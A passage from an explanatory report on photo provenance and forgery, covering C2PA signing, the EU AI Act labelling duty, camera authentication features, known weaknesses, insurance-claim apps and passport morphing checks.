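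C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials is "Maybe", and it says it doesn't want to create a two-tier system. As with receipts, a missing signature will be weak evidence of forgery until most genuine photos are signed.

### The EU's marking duty

Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format as artificially generated or manipulated. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the duty applies from 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market on or after that date, and from 2 December 2026 to older ones. Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, which Addleshaw Goddard (2026) summarises.

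The duty should make labels more common, but it doesn't require an insurer or shop to look for them. It also doesn't stop a claimant from sending a screenshot. People with an older model on their own computers can keep using it without a label.

Labels could also lead insurers to reject genuine claims. Many consumers in Verisk's survey saw nothing wrong with repairing a blurry claim photo, and if the repair tool uses AI and labels the result, a photo of real damage may arrive with an AI label. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, but some providers may label those edits anyway. An insurer should therefore use the label as a reason to ask for the original photo, and refuse the claim only if other evidence shows that the damage is fake.

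### Phones, cameras and platforms in 2026

Google's Pixel 10 phones sign every photo taken with the built-in camera app, according to Lynch and Hanna's *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (2025). The app has the highest assurance level that C2PA currently defines. Canon began offering a system for news organisations in May, with two professional cameras (Canon, 2026). Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony's equivalent became available to individual photographers in December. It covers only still images.

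Apple chose its own design, an optional mode called Apple Reference Image on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, announced in September (MacRumors, *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity*, 2026). *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains how it works. The camera sensor creates its own secret key in the factory and signs the raw pixels before they leave the hardware. The phone adds the earliest and latest times the photo could have been taken. If the owner later wants to prove the photo is genuine, Apple's servers check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign the result.

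This would suit a damage claim well. The owner can edit the ordinary photo, but the reference image still shows what the sensor recorded, and the time limits don't depend on the claimant's word. The record deliberately leaves out the location, which protects the owner but means it can't show that the car was at the scene. The owner also has to choose the mode before taking the picture, so the mode can't help a driver who has already taken an ordinary photo of the bumper and had it repaired.

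Platforms have started to show these records to ordinary users. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google Messages now displays the history of a photo that has Content Credentials, though only on Android and without judging whether the picture is real. An insurer's claims system needs its own software to display this history.

Most claimants probably can't send a signed photo yet. The phones that can sign photos are recent and fairly expensive, and few people photograph damaged goods with a professional camera. A shop that required signed refund photos would turn away most honest customers.

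### Nikon's revoked certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) launched an authenticity service with new firmware for its Z6III camera. Eight days later it confirmed a fault in the signing function and then suspended the service, according to an email to users quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Adam Horshack, a photographer, had shown that an ordinary function of the camera could be misused to get a valid signature on an image the camera hadn't genuinely captured. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon decided to revoke every certificate it had issued.

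Horshack got a camera to sign the wrong picture with the secret key it held, much as a genuine issuing system signed a Covid certificate for Adolf Hitler. C2PA's *FAQs* describe faking Content Credentials as infeasible because it would require breaking current cryptography, but Horshack's method didn't require that.

Revocation can also harm honest users, because checking software that detects it may reject genuine photos signed with the certificate as well as forgeries. Nikon can't ensure that the software detects a revocation, however. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested an AI image that Horshack had signed with a Nikon camera. More than six months after Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

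### What independent analysts found

Golaszewski and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, analysed C2PA's specifications, several checking tools and the programme that certifies products. They conclude that people shouldn't yet rely on the standard for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. One of them, Neal Krawetz, promotes a rival signing scheme and so has an interest in showing C2PA's weaknesses, but the group supports its main findings with altered files that the tools accepted.

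Several of the faults matter for insurance:

| Fault | Possible effect on a claim |
|---|---|
| Someone can replace the trusted timestamp without detection | Damage from before the policy began could appear to be recent |
| Some phones leave the GPS location outside the signed data | A photo could appear to come from a different car park |
| Tools needn't check for revoked certificates | A forgery signed with a compromised key could pass |
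| Some records stop validating when certificates expire | Genuine evidence could fail in a later dispute |

The timestamp fault occurs because the timestamp protects the signature and is therefore added after the photo is signed, so the signed data doesn't include it. Someone can replace the timestamp and the signature still passes. The location fault comes from a privacy feature that lets owners remove data such as GPS coordinates after taking a photo.

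Privacy also explains why checking for revoked certificates is optional. The standard allows software to ask a certificate authority about one certificate at a time, which can reveal what the user is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues would let the software download the whole list of revoked certificates so the authority wouldn't learn which one the user was checking, but C2PA forbids that method.

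Expired certificates are a problem for any organisation that keeps claim files for years. A signed image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. An insurer can reduce this risk by checking each photo when it arrives and storing the result with the claim.

C2PA doesn't seem to have published a direct reply to Golaszewski and colleagues. It says that version 2.3 of the standard improved how software validates data and detects tampering. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and Google's Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

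The two sides also disagree about certification. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the certification programme to those for Bluetooth and Wi-Fi and says it validates that products create, sign and read records correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues say the programme relies largely on what companies report about themselves, without examining their source code, and sets no security requirements for software that checks the records. Insurers depend on this software, so they should test their own tools on photographs with a revoked certificate or an altered location before trusting them.

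A picture's validly signed record can also contradict its watermark, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains. For example, the watermark may identify an AI generator that is missing from the record. Checking both would expose the contradiction.

### Photographing a screen

A camera can take a genuine, unedited photo of a screen showing a forged picture. The sensor's signature would be valid because the light did reach the sensor. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers raised this objection as soon as Apple published its design. Apple also runs a private AI model that checks whether the raw data looks like the output of its sensors, but Gregory notes that Apple doesn't specify in its technical paper whether this catches photos of screens.

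According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the company's cameras can verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. If that works reliably, it would help with photos of bumpers and vases, but not with receipts or payslips, which are flat. A photo of a forged paper receipt can still carry a valid signature, so an employer would learn almost nothing from the signature about whether the dinner took place.

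### A cracked bumper in an insurer's app

An insurer can avoid many of the problems with files by having claimants take the photos inside its own app. Suppose a driver reports a bumper cracked in a car park and claims $1,000. The app opens a session with the insurer's server, blocks pictures already stored on the phone, and prompts the driver to photograph the car from several angles, including the number plate. It sends each photo straight to the server, along with the phone's location and device details.

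| What the insurer receives | What it supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the server | The photo arrived during the claim session | When the bumper cracked |
| Phone's reported location | The phone was probably at the driver's home | Whether the collision happened in the car park |
| Device details | The insurer's own app probably sent the photo | Whether the camera was pointing at a car |
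| Number plate and several views | Which car the claim concerns | Whether the damage is older than the policy |

The app stops the easiest forgeries, in which the driver uploads a fully synthetic photo or one inpainted to make a scratch look like a crack. But *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that signing software on an untrusted device can certify only the data it receives, and describes the result as "garbage in, gospel out". If a forger replaces the camera's feed, the app will sign the false pictures. Asking for an unpredictable extra view during the session would make this harder, since the forger would need a matching picture immediately.

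A driver can pass off an old crack as new without forging anything, because an accurate photo taken at the right time and place doesn't show when the damage happened. To catch this, the insurer needs an earlier record of the car, such as the photos New York used to require. Insurers that introduce an app may therefore see fewer forged photos but more claims for old damage.

As with passport chips, honest people with old phones need another route, which forgers can use too. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 car claims of $1,000 each, 20 of them forged. If a tenth of the honest drivers can't use the app, 98 people need the other route, and all 20 forgers could say they need it too. Sending an adjuster to these 118 cars at $150 a visit costs $17,700. If the visits expose nine in ten forgeries, they save $18,000, slightly more than they cost. Sending an adjuster to all 1,000 cars would cost $150,000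 and still save only $18,000.

The calculation changes if most of the forgers can beat the app. If only five of them use the other route, the insurer spends about $15,500 on visits and saves $4,500. In either case, most of the people waiting for an adjuster are honest. An insurer's app could also exclude people because of their language, not just because they have an old phone. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* expects tools based on its standard to leave out languages with small markets.

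An insurer would struggle to measure how much fraud the app prevents, because VentaVid's review found no published figure for the share of claim photos that are forged. It could give the app to a random half of its claimants and compare average payouts. If the app stopped all the forgeries in this example, the average payout would fall by $20. With a standard deviation of $800 between claims, the insurer would need about 25,000 claims in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. The harm to honest people would be much easier to measure, by counting how many in each group start a claim and give up.

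### Passport portraits

A passport office has more control than an insurer because it can decide who takes the photo. This matters because software can blend photos of two people into one portrait that resembles both, which is called morphing. Face recognition software converts each face to a set of numbers and treats two faces as the same person if their numbers are close enough. The blended face's numbers lie between those of the two real faces, so it may match both. One person can then apply for a genuine passport, with a validly signed chip, that the other can also use.

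In 2018 the German activist group Peng! said it had obtained a genuine passport using a portrait that blended one of its members with Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. Such morphing doesn't depend on today's image generators, which came years later.

Software can look for signs of blending in the portrait alone or, if the office has a photo of the applicant that it already trusts, compare the two. NIST, the US standards agency, reported in August 2025 that the best portrait-only software could catch nearly all morphs (blended portraits) at a false alarm rate of 1%, if its developers had trained it on the same morphing program. Against unfamiliar programs, the catch rate could fall below 40%. Comparison with a trusted photo was more consistent, catching roughly 72–90%.

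False alarms limit what an office can do with either result. If it receives a million portraits a year, ten of them morphed, a check with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 10,000 honest applicants and at most ten morphs. The office could not reasonably refuse everyone flagged, but it could ask them to come in for a new photo.

Since 1 May 2025, Germany has required applicants for passports and identity cards to use a digital photo taken at the office or by an approved photo business, although offices could still accept paper photos during a transition that ended in July. The business uploads the photo through a secure system and gives the applicant a code, which the office uses to retrieve it. The applicant never handles the image file, so submitting a morph would require the help of a dishonest photographer or someone with access to the system. In Britain, applicants can still upload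 a photo taken at home.
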